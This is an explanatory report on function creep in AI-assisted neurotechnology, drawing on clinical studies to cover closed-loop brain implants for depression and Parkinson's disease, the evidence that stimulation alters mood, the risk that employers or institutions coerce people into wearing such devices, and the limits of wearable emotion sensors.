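# Function creep in AI-driven neurotechnology: from assistive devices to the regulation of behaviour

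## What does function creep mean for devices that read or change the brain?

Neurotechnology means devices and procedures that record or alter the activity of the nervous system. Doctors use it to control tremor in Parkinson's disease, to interrupt epileptic seizures and to let paralysed people operate computers, and companies sell simpler versions as headsets for gaming and concentration. Function creep is the gradual extension of a technology beyond the purpose for which people accepted it, without a fresh decision to allow it. In neurotechnology, the worry is that employers, schools, insurers or states could end up using equipment accepted as treatment to manage how people feel and behave. Artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly interprets the signals and adjusts the stimulation.

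One implant shows how little equipment has to change to serve a new purpose. *Personalized brain stimulation could treat untreatable depression* (Freeman, 2021) describes how a team at the University of California, San Francisco treated Sarah, a 36-year-old woman whose severe depression had resisted antidepressants and electroconvulsive therapy. For ten days, the researchers recorded from ten temporary electrodes in her brain while she rated her symptoms. Her worst moments coincided with high activity in the amygdala, a region involved in emotion. The team then implanted a commercial stimulator, the NeuroPace RNS System, with one lead in the amygdala and another in a deeper area where test pulses had consistently relieved her depression. When the implant detected the amygdala pattern, it delivered a six-second pulse, up to 300 times a day. Sarah could not feel the pulses. She went into remission,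 and a year into therapy she said the device had kept her depression at bay. She is only one patient, and *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* describes deep brain stimulation (DBS), which is stimulation through implanted electrodes, as still largely experimental for depression.

Suppose, hypothetically, that an employer made the working implant a condition of Sarah's job, or that a parole board made a similar one a condition of someone's release from prison. The electrodes and pulses would be the same as before, and the wearer might feel just as well. But switching the device off would now mean losing a job or returning to prison, and the employer or the board would have an interest in how the device was working.

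### What counts as function creep

Writers on surveillance and data protection often use the term "function creep", usually as an accusation. The legal scholar Koops (2021) noted in *The concept of function creep* that hundreds of publications a year used the term, but nobody had written a paper on the concept itself. Koops defines it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable" change in what a data-processing system is supposed to do.

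In that definition, "transformative" excludes ordinary upgrades, because the change has to be one of kind. "Imperceptibly" means that people see only small steps, which look like continuous improvement even though the system has changed direction. "Contestable" means that reasonable people could have objected to the change if anyone had put it to them. Kornweitz's *Change as a trace of dominant norms* gives the example of a system that controls who may enter company grounds, then starts to track attendance, and later checks whether workers wear face masks and keep their distance.

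Koops's definition covers data-processing systems, which is slightly too narrow for neurotechnology. It includes Sarah's implant, which processes brain signals, but excludes a stimulator that delivers fixed pulses and records nothing, even though a court or an employer could still use that stimulator for a new purpose. The broader wording, a technology that outgrows the purpose for which people accepted it, covers both devices.

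Three related practices are easy to confuse with function creep. One is open repurposing, in which someone publicly decides to put a device to a new use. *Novel subscalp and intracranial devices to wirelessly record and analyze continuous EEG* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the RNS System in 2013 for adults with drug-resistant focal epilepsy. Its move into psychiatry took place through published clinical studies. In a more formal case, in December 2026, the FDA extended the clearance of BrainsWay's Deep TMS, a magnetic stimulator, to adults with depression who also have symptoms of post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). According to Derman (2026), in *FDA Clears Deep TMS for MDD With Comorbid PTSD Symptoms*, the clearance rests on retrospective data from 661 patients at 28 US centres. Whether such data suffice is open to dispute, but the decision is public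 and the FDA is accountable for it.

Doctors prescribe off-label when they use an approved product for a condition its approval doesn't cover. This too involves a new decision, though the doctor makes it in private and for one patient's benefit. Off-label prescribing can contribute to function creep if individual prescriptions add up to a routine that nobody has reviewed.

Function creep also differs from misuse, because people come to regard the new use as normal, which makes it harder to oppose. A short explainer, *function creep*, gives the example of a hammer, which someone can use to crush a skull even though that is not its function. Similarly, someone could hack an implant to hurt its wearer, but nobody will come to regard that as what the implant is for.

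Kornweitz, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, thinks the idea of function creep rests on a mistake. On this view, developers build algorithmic systems so that others can repurpose them, and the word "creep" treats this routine behaviour as an anomaly. It also leaves open who had the authority to define the original purpose. The objection works well for consumer headsets, whose makers can promise something as loose as "focus" or "wellness" and so leave room for almost any later use. It is weaker for medical implants, because their manufacturers must declare an intended purpose. That declaration largely decides whether medical-device law applies, and it provides a written baseline for judging later uses.

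### Three families of device

*Literature Review* (Cenolli, 2024), prepared for the Nuffield Council on Bioethics in the UK, cites a classification of neurotechnologies into those that measure the brain, those that intervene in it, and those that do both. AI contributes something different to each type.

Devices that measure the brain include scanners and electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up electrical activity, usually through electrodes on the scalp. The raw recording means little to a layperson, but AI finds patterns in it and turns them into a label, such as "drowsy" or "seizure". The recordings are neural data, and the labels and scores that software derives from them are inferred mental data. An employer or teacher would normally want the inferred data. Some labels are much better founded than others. Detecting seizures is established practice, but in its *TechDispatch on Neurodata*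 (2024), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the privacy watchdog for the EU's institutions, regards the scientific validity of AI emotion recognition as unproven.

Brain-computer interfaces (BCIs) turn brain signals into commands or other outputs for a computer. *Consent in flux* distinguishes active BCIs, where the user performs a mental task such as imagining a movement, from reactive BCIs, which rely on the user's attention to an outside stimulus, and passive BCIs, which measure ongoing brain activity without any voluntary effort. Passive BCIs are the most exposed to function creep because users cannot stop producing brain activity while wearing the sensor, whereas the user of an active BCI can avoid moving a cursor by not imagining the movement.

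Devices that only stimulate the brain use settings that a clinician has chosen. Most DBS works this way, as does magnetic stimulation through the scalp. AI models can help tailor those settings to the patient, but Ruiz-Mateos Serrano, Troughton and colleagues (2025) caution in *From Neural Sensing to Stimulation* that such models often need extensive validation.

Devices that do both are called closed-loop devices. They measure a signal from the body and use it to adjust their own stimulation. AI can help to find the signal to follow, recognise it in real time and choose the response. In Sarah's case, researchers used machine-learning models to test whether amygdala activity could reveal her severe states. Langbein, Boddeti and colleagues (2025), in *Intracranial closed-loop neuromodulation as an intervention for neuropsychiatric disorders*, report a mean accuracy of 77% in the recordings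 from her temporary electrodes. But the implanted device followed a fixed rule, delivering the pulse when it detected the pattern. Controllers that learn by trial and error how best to stimulate exist in research, but Ruiz-Mateos Serrano and colleagues describe their real-time use in humans as rare.

### The four parts of a control loop

Closed loops are familiar in medicine. A heart pacemaker is one, and so is an insulin pump that follows blood sugar. Each has four parts:

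1. A sensor picks up a signal from the body.
2. An estimate turns the signal into a claim about the person's state, for instance that blood sugar is high or that depression has become severe.
3. A target defines the state that the loop should bring about or maintain.
4. An action pushes the person towards the target, after which the sensor picks up the result and the cycle starts again.

In Sarah's device, the sensor was the lead in her amygdala, the estimate was that a certain pattern meant severe depression, the target was for her to be out of that state, and the action was the six-second pulse.

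In brain surgery, "target" also means the place that receives the stimulation. DeepAxtiv, a closed-loop depression implant that a Zhejiang University team unveiled in November 2026, has separate components for choosing that place, turning brain activity into indicators of depressive symptoms, and adjusting the stimulation. Inside BCI's *Zhejiang University team says its brain implant put five of six patients* (2026) describes all three components and reports results from six patients, with no control group. None of the components determines how cheerful, calm or alert the patient should be, so people have to decide that, and the engineering does little to restrict who makes the decision.

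The loop also acts on the estimate, which can be wrong. Langbein and colleagues note that in a pilot study of two women with binge eating disorder, the brain signal that preceded an episode also appeared during normal processes such as sleep. A patient who is free to complain can get a false trigger corrected, but someone whose job depends on the device has reason not to report it.

A loop does not have to include an implant or be fully automatic, so a device that can measure but not stimulate the brain can still be part of a system for steering behaviour. The EDPS describes a fictitious but representative classroom in which pupils wear headsets and the teacher sees each child's concentration on a dashboard in real time. The teacher completes the loop by changing the lesson or speaking to a child because of the score.

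### Assistive and regulatory use

Assistive use serves a goal the wearer or patient has chosen and can withdraw, while regulatory use steers a person's mood or conduct towards a goal someone else has set. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who sets the goal, who benefits, and whether the person can stop without penalty.

Stopping the use of a device may hurt even when nobody is applying pressure. Inside BCI reports that one DeepAxtiv patient's symptoms changed markedly when her doctors switched the stimulation off and eased when they switched it back on. That kind of relapse is part of the illness, whereas "penalty" here means something another person adds, such as dismissal, a lost discount or detention. But the worse the relapse, the more leverage someone has if they pay for the device or control its settings.

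Many real arrangements fall somewhere between the two uses.

Parents might choose neurofeedback, a technique that shows people their own brain activity so that they can learn to change it, for a child with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder. The parents set the target and the child may have no real power to stop, as with most medicine for children. The arrangement is still close to assistive if the aim is to relieve something that troubles the child. It moves towards regulatory use if the aim is a quieter classroom, or if the child grows old enough to object and the adults continue anyway.

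Compulsory psychiatric treatment is a harder case. The law in many countries allows doctors to treat some severely ill patients against their will. The patient may benefit greatly, and may later be grateful, but does not choose the treatment's target and cannot stop it. Researchers have so far tended to be cautious. For example, a trial of DBS for treatment-resistant depression at a Zhejiang University hospital excludes patients in involuntary hospital care, according to its listing on TrialX. If doctors did use such an implant in compulsory treatment, it would matter a great deal whether they tuned it to relieve the patient's suffering or to make the patient easier to manage. An observer might not be able to tell which, because the patient could look calm in both cases.

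In 2019 the company SmartCap launched LifeBand, a headband with EEG sensors that tracks fatigue, according to the business site Verdict. A lorry driver who buys one and hears a private warning is using an assistive device. If the employer requires the headband, the driver and other road users still benefit from avoiding crashes, but the driver can no longer freely take it off. If the employer also keeps the scores and consults them when assigning shifts, the headband has become a means of managing the driver, even though the sensor may be the same.

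These cases differ by degree, and the three questions can have different answers for the same device. The freedom to stop probably deserves the most weight in practice, because an outsider can check what happens to people who refuse, whereas employers and institutions can always say a target is for the wearer's own good.

### What can change while the hardware stays the same

Five things can change without a new device:

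- The data's use. Recordings from 274 participants in clinical trials of the RNS System later served to train and evaluate an AI seizure classifier, as *Using vision transformers for electrographic seizure classification to aid physician review* describes. That reuse stays close to medicine. A school that mined attention scores for signs of psychiatric illness would have gone much further with data that were no harder to collect. The ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, considers that the purpose of processing, more than the technology, will often decide whether such data fall into the law's most protected category.

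- The target. A clinician can reprogram a closed-loop stimulator without another operation. The same electrodes could in principle serve to end severe depression, to keep someone cheerful, or to damp down anger that has a good cause. How far stimulation can actually produce such states is a separate, empirical matter.

- The population. The RNS System went from people with epilepsy to people with depression, obsessive-compulsive disorder, PTSD and binge eating disorder. The psychiatric studies that Langbein and colleagues review used it in six patients altogether, so this is a small and open extension. A larger one would be to healthy people. Ruiz-Mateos Serrano and colleagues mention suggestions that adaptive systems could find uses in education, gaming, athletics and the military.

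- The setting. A sensor can move from the clinic to the home and on to the workplace, where different people hold power over the wearer. The ICO expects that employers may routinely deploy neurotechnology for safety, productivity and recruitment, which is a forecast and not a description of current practice.

- The terms of consent. *Projections and the Potential Societal Impact of the Future of Neurotechnologies* raises the possibility that neurotechnology could become an explicit or implicit job requirement if it proves to improve performance. This is the change in the hypothetical version of Sarah's case. Her employer need not touch the electrodes, see the recordings or alter a single setting. It is enough that she would lose her job by switching the implant off, because from then on the target stays in place whether or not she still wants it.

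## How does closed-loop stimulation work, and how far can it change mood?

Doctors already use closed-loop stimulation to treat epilepsy and Parkinson's disease, but it is still experimental for mood disorders. Electrical stimulation can change how a person feels, sometimes within seconds. However, controlled trials in depression have had mixed results, and there is no good evidence that a device can hold a healthy person's mood at a chosen level.

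### From a brain signal to a pulse

Adaptive DBS automatically adjusts stimulation to the patient's brain activity. Its use in Parkinson's disease is a useful example because researchers understand the biomarker fairly well. In *Principles of Physiologic Closed-Loop Controllers in Neuromodulation*, Marks, van Rheede and colleagues compare adaptive DBS to a home thermostat.

A closed-loop device starts by recording brain activity through the same electrodes it uses for stimulation. They pick up local field potentials, the small voltage changes that many neighbouring neurons produce together. These signals are so faint that electrical signals from the heart, or the stimulation itself, can mask them. When that happens, the device can switch to constant stimulation.

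Software then extracts a biomarker, a measurable signal that indicates a symptom or state. In Parkinson's disease, this is usually beta power, the strength of brain rhythms at roughly 13 to 30 cycles per second. Beta power tends to be high when a patient moves slowly, and it falls as medication takes effect.

A classifier turns the biomarker into an estimate of the patient's state. The simplest classifier is a cut-off, which classifies symptoms as present when beta power rises above a certain level. A more complex one is a machine-learning model trained on brain recordings paired with symptom ratings.

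Finally, a control rule compares the estimate with the target and sets the stimulator's dose. The dose consists of the strength, shape and timing of the pulses and the electrode contacts that deliver them.

The biomarker is usually the weak point of a closed-loop system. Some biomarkers track the severity of the illness, some show only that the treatment is having a brief effect on the brain, and some measure little more than how much energy reached the tissue. A loop can therefore keep its biomarker on target without relieving the symptom. Closed-loop spinal cord stimulators for chronic pain, for example, measure how strongly nerve fibres respond to each pulse and adjust the next pulse to keep that response steady as the patient moves. Marks and colleagues stress that the response is not a measure of pain. Similarly, a device advertised as regulating mood could be regulating a signal only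 loosely connected to mood.

### Threshold triggering and continuous adjustment

The NeuroPace RNS System, the epilepsy implant that Sarah's doctors adapted for depression, delivers a short burst of stimulation only when a feature of the recorded brain activity crosses a programmed threshold. It gives at most five treatments in a row for one episode, then waits for the signal to return to normal. The clinician also sets a daily maximum. The device has no setting for how the patient should feel. To change its effect, someone would lower or raise the threshold so that the bursts came more or less often.

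Adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease adjusts a current that is normally already on. *Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* describes two modes. The single-threshold mode raises the current quickly when beta power crosses one level, to shorten long bursts of beta activity. The dual-threshold mode changes the current slowly to keep beta power between an upper and a lower level as each dose of medication takes hold and wears off.

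Researchers have also tried proportional control, in which the size of the response depends on the size of the signal. Applied to mood, a simple proportional rule would be:

current = k × (target − estimated mood), when the estimate is below the target, and otherwise zero.

Here k determines how strongly the device reacts. In an invented example, mood runs from 0 to 100 and k is 0.1 milliamperes (mA) per point. If the estimate is 40 and the target is 50, the device delivers 0.1 × 10 = 1 mA. If someone raises the target to 60, it delivers 0.1 × 20 = 2 mA.

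Those are only the starting currents, because the mood estimate changes once stimulation begins. Suppose, again using invented numbers, that each milliampere lifts mood by 10 points. With the target at 50, the gap narrows as mood rises, the current drops, and the loop settles at a mood of 45 and a current of 0.5 mA. With the target at 60, it settles at a mood of 50 and a current of 1 mA. A purely proportional rule always stops short of its target, so engineers often add a term that keeps growing while a gap remains.

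With the same electrodes, biomarker and software, a device set to 50 might keep severe depression away, while one set to 60 might keep an employee cheerful through a night shift because the employer prefers it. In present devices, the clinician sets this number, along with the limits on the current and the rules for changing it. Patients have much less control. People with the epilepsy implant can suspend treatment by holding a magnet within an inch of it, but Marks and colleagues add that whoever programs the implant can disable this feature.

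The rule also assumes that one score captures mood, that more current raises the score, and that the effect arrives quickly enough for the device to respond to it. Marks and colleagues note that the benefits of stimulation in depression may take weeks or months to appear. More current can also make a patient feel worse. In that case the controller would respond to the falling score by adding current, which would lower the score further, until the current reached the clinician's limit. More sophisticated controllers might avoid this problem by predicting how the brain will respond, but *Predictive neuromodulation of cingulo-frontal neural dynamics in major depressive disorder* tested one for depression only in simulation.

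### What patients can already get

The epilepsy implant has the longest record. Marks and colleagues followed patients after the device's approval and found that seizures had fallen by 82% overall about three years after surgery. The reduction was 90% when seizures began in the outer layer of the brain and 73.5% when they began deep in the temporal lobe. Only 255 of the 324 people who received the implant had usable data, and the others may have done worse.

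The FDA approved adaptive DBS for Parkinson's disease in 2025. The main trial, ADAPT-PD, enrolled 68 people who were stable on continuous DBS. Researchers first checked whether each person could tolerate the two adaptive modes. Those who tolerated both spent 30 days on each, in random order and without knowing which was which. Those who tolerated only one mode tried just that mode. Participants could then stay on adaptive stimulation for another ten months.

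Patients kept diaries of their "on" time, the hours when their symptoms were under control, and the researchers counted the hours without troublesome involuntary movements. The trial's main goal was a modest one, that at least half of the participants would lose no more than a set amount of this time compared with continuous DBS. *Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports that 91% of those in the dual-threshold mode and 79% in the single-threshold mode stayed within a limit of two hours a day, but the researchers chose that limit after the fact.

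Adaptive DBS may work better than continuous DBS, not just as well. Marks and colleagues, some of whom work for device manufacturers, report that the dual-threshold mode added 1.3 hours of "on" time a day. The trial's own report describes the improvement as exploratory. Participants also knew when they had switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation, which could have influenced what they recorded in their diaries.

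*Chronic Adaptive DBS Provides Similar "On" Time with Trend of Improvement* reports that 98% of participants chose to remain on adaptive DBS. That percentage must apply to a smaller group than the original 68, because *Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* gives about 40 people in the long-term phase. Results were more mixed in everyday care. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease* describes eight patients who compared adaptive and conventional stimulation at home, unblinded. Well-being improved for the group as a whole but clearly in only three patients, and six chose to keep the adaptive mode. In some cases, electrical interference caused the device to adapt wrongly.

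So closed-loop control of a brain signal is a working medical technology. But the Parkinson's system has two advantages that a system for mood lacks: it relies on a biomarker that researchers have found in many patients, and doctors can check the result by watching someone walk.

### Finding a signal for mood

Researchers can find brain signals that rise and fall with a person's feelings, at least in people with implanted electrodes. The Brain & Behavior Research Foundation's *Highly Individualized Deep-Brain Stimulation Helps a Patient With Severe Treatment-Resistant Depression* mentions a 2018 study, funded through a programme of DARPA, the US military research agency, in which brain recordings correlated with anxiety in 13 people. *Personalized Closed-Loop DBS for Severe Treatment-Resistant Major Depression*, a set of slides by Krystal, Chang and colleagues on later work, reports that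 in the same programme, stimulating part of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, immediately improved mood and reduced a slow rhythm there that tracked mood.

In Sarah's case, the researchers had to build a biomarker for her alone. *Closed-loop neuromodulation in an individual with treatment-resistant depression* (Scangos, Khambhati and colleagues, 2021) reports that she completed 335 sets of mood ratings during her ten days with temporary electrodes. The researchers then used machine-learning models to find features in the recordings that separated her worse periods from her better ones. Fast activity in the amygdala, known as gamma power, was enough on its own to tell them apart. Once she had the permanent implant, the number of times this activity crossed a threshold in ten minutes indicated with 87% accuracy whether her symptoms were severe.

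Other work has used AI to find a slower-changing signal. Fierce Biotech's *AI uncovers biomarker to predict deep brain stimulation successes in depression* describes a study in which ten people with treatment-resistant depression received DBS for six months. Nine improved significantly and seven reached remission. The researchers applied AI to recordings from six of them and found a pattern that marked their recovery. A doctor might use this signal to distinguish a relapse from a bad week. It would be little use for correcting mood from minute to minute, because it reflects a lasting change of state.

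*Prefrontal-bed nucleus of the stria terminalis physiological and neuropsychological biomarkers* used machine learning in a trial with 26 patients to look for signs of who would benefit. According to Neuroscience News, low activity in one frequency band before treatment predicted a better response.

The AI in these studies analysed recordings and helped people choose a signal or forecast an outcome. It did not set a target mood for anyone from moment to moment. If DeepAxtiv, the Zhejiang University implant, works as its developers describe, its software also adjusts the settings.

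All of this also depends on honest ratings. A model can learn to recognise Sarah's severe states only because she reported them, and someone whose employer or parole officer wanted the data would have a strong reason to report feeling fine. A personal mood biomarker is therefore hard to build under coercion, but that difficulty gives less protection to someone who already helped to build one as a patient.

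### Does stimulation relieve depression?

Closed-loop stimulation has to improve mood as well as detect a signal that reflects it. Blinded and unblinded studies provide sharply different evidence on whether it improves mood.

In a sham-controlled trial of DBS, every participant has the surgery, but some receive no active stimulation during the comparison period. Krystal and colleagues summarise two such trials in depression. In the first, which had 29 patients, 20% responded to active stimulation and 14% to sham. In the second, which had 90, the figures were 20% and 17%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the larger trial was stopped early because it looked unlikely to succeed. The smaller trial was meant to recruit 208 people, according to NEJM Journal Watch, and its blinded phase lasted four months.

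Results are much better in unblinded studies. Figee, Riva Posse and Mayberg (2025), in *Symptom specific deep brain stimulation for depression*, cite a meta-analysis in which about half of 275 patients with severe depression were long-term responders. Almost everything else had failed for these patients, so a lasting response in half of them is hard to dismiss. But without a comparison group, researchers cannot tell how much of the improvement came from stimulation and how much from expectation, close medical attention or the natural course of the illness.

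Several DBS researchers blame the trials' failures on how the stimulation was delivered. Widge, Malone and Dougherty (2018), in *Closing the Loop on Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Depression*, attribute the failures to "over-enthusiasm for an immature technology". Krystal and colleagues argue that the best site differs from patient to patient and that standard DBS takes months to work, which would make a short trial of one fixed site likely to fail. The placebo response cannot explain the whole gap, since only 14 to 17% of the sham patients responded. Still, the argument about delivery could be used to excuse almost any negative result, and settling it requires blinded trials of the personalised method.

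Those trials are under way, but the results so far are limited. In the 26-patient trial, half of the participants responded and 35% reached remission during the open-label phase, when everyone knew that the stimulation was on. The blinded results were not yet available when Neuroscience News covered the study. Figee and colleagues list two further trials, TRANSCEND in the United States and FORESEE III in Europe, and state that no regulator had approved DBS for depression as of July 2025. *Deep Brain Stimulation for Depression Informed by Intracranial Recordings* reports remission in a double-blind phase, but in only one patient, whose own brain recordings researchers had used to calculate the stimulation settings.

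There is even less evidence for closed-loop stimulation. Sarah's score on a depression scale, which Scangos and colleagues describe as running up to 54, fell from 33 to 14 after 12 days of stimulation and dropped below 10, the level for remission, several months later. Improvement that fast is very unusual in someone who has been ill since childhood. Her stimulating electrode was in the ventral capsule and ventral striatum, the same region stimulated in the failed 29-patient trial. Her improvement fits the view that this region is the right target for only some people, though one patient cannot establish it.

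It is also unclear how much the closed loop contributed. The implant detected the amygdala pattern 468 times a day on average, but the researchers capped treatment at 300 six-second bursts, or 30 minutes of stimulation, a day. On most days she therefore probably reached the cap whatever her mood, and received about the same dose as a timer would have delivered during waking hours. The timing of the bursts may still have mattered, but that cannot be determined from this case.

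The follow-up trial, PReSiDio, should be able to test whether it matters that stimulation responds to the biomarker. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes a final stage in which patients switch between closed-loop stimulation and fixed bursts that ignore the biomarker, without knowing when the switch happens. ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Major Depression (PReSiDio)* also lists a period with stimulation off. Weiler reported a plan for 12 patients. Krystal and colleagues' slides list six participants but give no outcomes, and the trial's listing still shows it as enrolling. The same university has begun a separate study of the implant in bipolar depression, according to UCSF's *Closed-Loop Deep Brain Stimulation for Treatment-Resistant Bipolar Depression*. This is a demanding test because people with bipolar disorder are prone to mania as well as depression.

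DeepAxtiv has the best reported results. Inside BCI reports that all six patients responded and five reached remission, within one to eight weeks. The team compares this with average DBS response and remission rates of 54% and 41%. But there was no control group, the team has not published a paper, and the team's leader founded the company that hopes to sell the system. The most persuasive evidence is that one woman relapsed after doctors switched her stimulation off. However, Inside BCI notes that nobody reported blinding that test, so she may have known when the current was off. The company plans registration trials in 2027.

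The best blinded evidence for personalised closed-loop treatment of an inner state comes from chronic pain. Hoodline (2026) describes a trial in which researchers mapped the brains of six people with severe nerve pain and implanted stimulators in the five who responded. The closed-loop treatment beat sham stimulation in a double-blind comparison. The sample is tiny and pain differs from mood, but this comparison is much stronger evidence than any yet available for closed-loop stimulation in depression.

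### When stimulation lifts mood too far

The clearest evidence that electrical stimulation can raise mood above a normal level comes from side effects. Many of the patients affected were receiving deep brain stimulation (DBS) for movement problems, so the change in mood was unintended.

*Psychiatric disorders after deep brain stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus* reviews cases in Parkinson's disease, where surgeons often stimulate the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure that helps control movement. Some patients developed mania or its milder form, hypomania. They felt euphoric and grandiose, slept little and talked fast, and a few gambled or drove dangerously. Doctors could usually reverse the change by reducing the stimulation or moving it to a different contact on the electrode. The exact site of stimulation matters a great deal. *Elevated Mood Induced by Subthalamic Nucleus Deep Brain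 Stimulation* describes a 73-year-old man whose mood rose when one particular part of the nucleus was stimulated.

Experiments have produced smaller versions of the same effects. According to *Proceedings of the 11th Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank*, brief low-frequency stimulation shifted Parkinson's patients towards more positive feelings in an emotional task, and high-frequency stimulation of the lower contacts made patients more willing to take risks. Stimulation thus affected how patients made choices as well as how they felt, which suggests that deliberately raising a wearer's mood might also change their judgement unintentionally.

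Some patients enjoy the mood changes that stimulation can cause. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* is based on interviews with 18 people. Seven had gone through hypomanic phases of about two days after a change in settings, usually an increase in voltage. Most of the seven enjoyed these phases and wished they had lasted longer, though two found their high spirits a bit too much.

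Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* recounts the best-known case, which comes from a 2012 article by Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, "How happy is too happy?" A 33-year-old German man had electrodes in his nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and severe anxiety. After he came to hospital for a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried settings from 1 to 5 volts and asked him to rate his happiness and anxiety on a scale from 1 to 10.

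| Setting | Happiness | Anxiety |
|---|---|---|
| 1 volt | about 2 | 8 |
| 2 volts | 3 | 6 |
| 3 volts | close to normal | close to normal |
| 4 volts | 10 | none |
| 5 volts | "fantastic but a bit too much" | 7 |

They agreed on 3 volts. The next day, before going home, the man asked for a higher setting because he wanted to be a little happier in the coming weeks. Synofzik refused, saying that permanent rapture might be unhealthy and that a person needs room for natural swings of mood. The man accepted this but later stopped coming to his check-ups.

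The ratings come from one man in one session, and the voltage seems to have gone up step by step, so he may have expected to feel better each time. But expectation alone can't easily explain a jump from about 3 to 10 within two volts. The stimulator had no sensor and no AI. A doctor adjusted the voltage, the patient described how he felt, and they negotiated a target. An automatic loop could have replaced the conversation, but someone would still have had to choose between 3 volts and 4.

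The case also shows why it would be dangerous to follow a simple rule of increasing stimulation to improve mood. When the setting rose from 4 to 5 volts, the man's anxiety went from nothing to nearly its original level. Scangos and colleagues saw a milder version of this effect in Sarah. At 1 mA she could not feel the pulses and they helped her, but at 2 mA she noticed them and on some trials felt worse.

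Giving patients full control of their stimulation is also risky. Nautilus describes a case from 1986 in which an American woman received an electrode for chronic pain and a device that let her stimulate herself. She found the sensation erotic and spent whole days pressing the button. She neglected her family and her hygiene, and developed an open sore on the finger she used. So the person wearing a device can choose a harmful target too. Whether people should be free to choose their own mood is a separate ethical question.

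### From treating illness to steering ordinary mood

For now, the strongest limit is the need for brain surgery to implant the electrodes, and problems are fairly common. Of the 18 people interviewed about DBS for obsessive-compulsive disorder, nine reported trouble with memory and six with finding words, and several needed further operations to fix leads or batteries. In 2018, Nautilus put the price at about $20,000 for the equipment and $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care. Employers are unlikely to pay that to improve the mood of healthy workers. The more realistic concern is for the growing number of people who already have an implant for a medical reason.

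Non-invasive stimulation avoids surgery but is much less precise. In *Personalized High-Definition Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation for the Treatment of Depression*, Jog, Norris and colleagues (2025) passed a weak current through the scalps of people with moderate to severe depression on 12 consecutive working days. Among the 71 participants, mood improved significantly more with active than with sham treatment. The trial was better controlled than most implant studies, but its result still needs replication. Focused ultrasound can reach deeper areas without surgery, but *Durable effects of deep brain ultrasonic neuromodulation on major depression* (Riis, Feldman and colleagues, 2023) describes its use in a single patient. These treatments are given in sessions, so a person can refuse the next one, and they usually don't track mood in real time. Doing so would probably require wearable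 sensors, which have their own problems detecting emotion.

The need for a personal biomarker is another obstacle. Finding Sarah's took ten days of brain recordings and hundreds of ratings, and Scangos and colleagues do not know whether the same signal exists in other people or how much it will drift over time. AI could shorten the process if it learned patterns common to many patients, but small trials provide few recordings. A fixed dose needs no biomarker. The man in the Synofzik case went from gloom to bliss on an ordinary open-loop stimulator, so the difficulty of reading mood limits precise control far more than crude control.

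Switching a device off may not undo everything it did. *A Brain 'Pacemaker' Could Be in Your Future* (Prada, 2026) describes a study of monkeys at Mount Sinai in New York in which DBS increased the insulation around nerve fibres in circuits related to mood. If the same happens in people, it might help to explain why some patients keep improving for months. Some effects might also persist after a patient withdraws consent and the stimulation stops.

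The hardest question is whether results in sick people carry over to healthy ones. Researchers who treat depression disagree about what DBS does. The neurologist Helen Mayberg, who helped introduce DBS for depression, believes it removes a painful process and adds no happiness. In the Nautilus article she describes bringing patients "from minus 10 to 0" and leaving the rest to them. If she is right, stimulating her preferred site, the subcallosal cingulate, would do nothing for someone merely dissatisfied with life. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer sees the loss of pleasure as the core of depression and stimulates a pathway in the reward system instead. He says he has never seen hypomania in those patients, and that too much current makes them tingle, as if they had drunk too much coffee.

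Both could be right about their own patients. If so, how far stimulation can change ordinary mood depends heavily on where the electrodes are. An implant that relieves depression at Mayberg's site might do little to make an employer's healthy staff more cheerful, however high the target was set. An implant in the nucleus accumbens might do more, given what happened at 4 volts, but the same man was anxious again at 5. Nobody has run the trial that would settle this, because it would require brain surgery on healthy people.

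## How well can wearable sensors detect emotion?

Under controlled conditions, wearable sensors can detect physical arousal, drowsiness and mental effort fairly well. They are much less reliable at identifying which emotion a person is feeling, especially when the person is new to the system or is going about daily life. Many of the accuracies above 90% reported in studies come from tests that are very different from real use.

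### What each sensor measures

Affect detection means estimating emotion or mood from bodily signals. Systems use one or more of the following:

- Scalp EEG records brain activity through the skull, which weakens and blurs the signals. Activity in the forehead and jaw muscles can drown them out.
- Heart sensors record each beat, either electrically through a chest strap or optically through a watch that shines light into the skin. The heart speeds up with fear, but also with joy or a flight of stairs.
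- Skin conductance rises when a person sweats slightly. It follows arousal, meaning how worked up someone is, but a pleasant surprise and a nasty one can look the same.
- Muscle sensors on the skin detect tension, including the start of a smile or frown too faint to see.
- Microphones capture the pitch, loudness and rhythm of speech, and some systems also analyse the words.
- Cameras follow movements of the face, such as raised cheeks or lowered brows.

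People can fake a smile or a cheerful voice more easily than they can control their sweating. Singh, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *FEEL*, therefore regard bodily signals as a more direct measure of emotion than faces or voices. But a bodily signal can have several causes, even if it is hard to fake.

### How a model learns to name an emotion

To train a model, researchers need recordings from moments when they know, or think they know, what each person felt. They often induce the emotion. For SEED, a widely used EEG dataset, 15 people watched 15 film clips in each of three sessions, according to *Beyond Modeling Order* (2026). The clips were meant to make them feel positive, neutral or negative. A larger dataset, FACED, covers 123 people and nine emotions. Other researchers ask people what they feel, or have trained observers judge it.

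Software then cuts the recordings into windows, often one to ten seconds long, and calculates features from each, such as the strength of a brain rhythm or the variation in time between heartbeats. Some neural networks learn features directly from the raw signal. Training adjusts the model so that its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. Researchers then test the model on recordings they left out of training.

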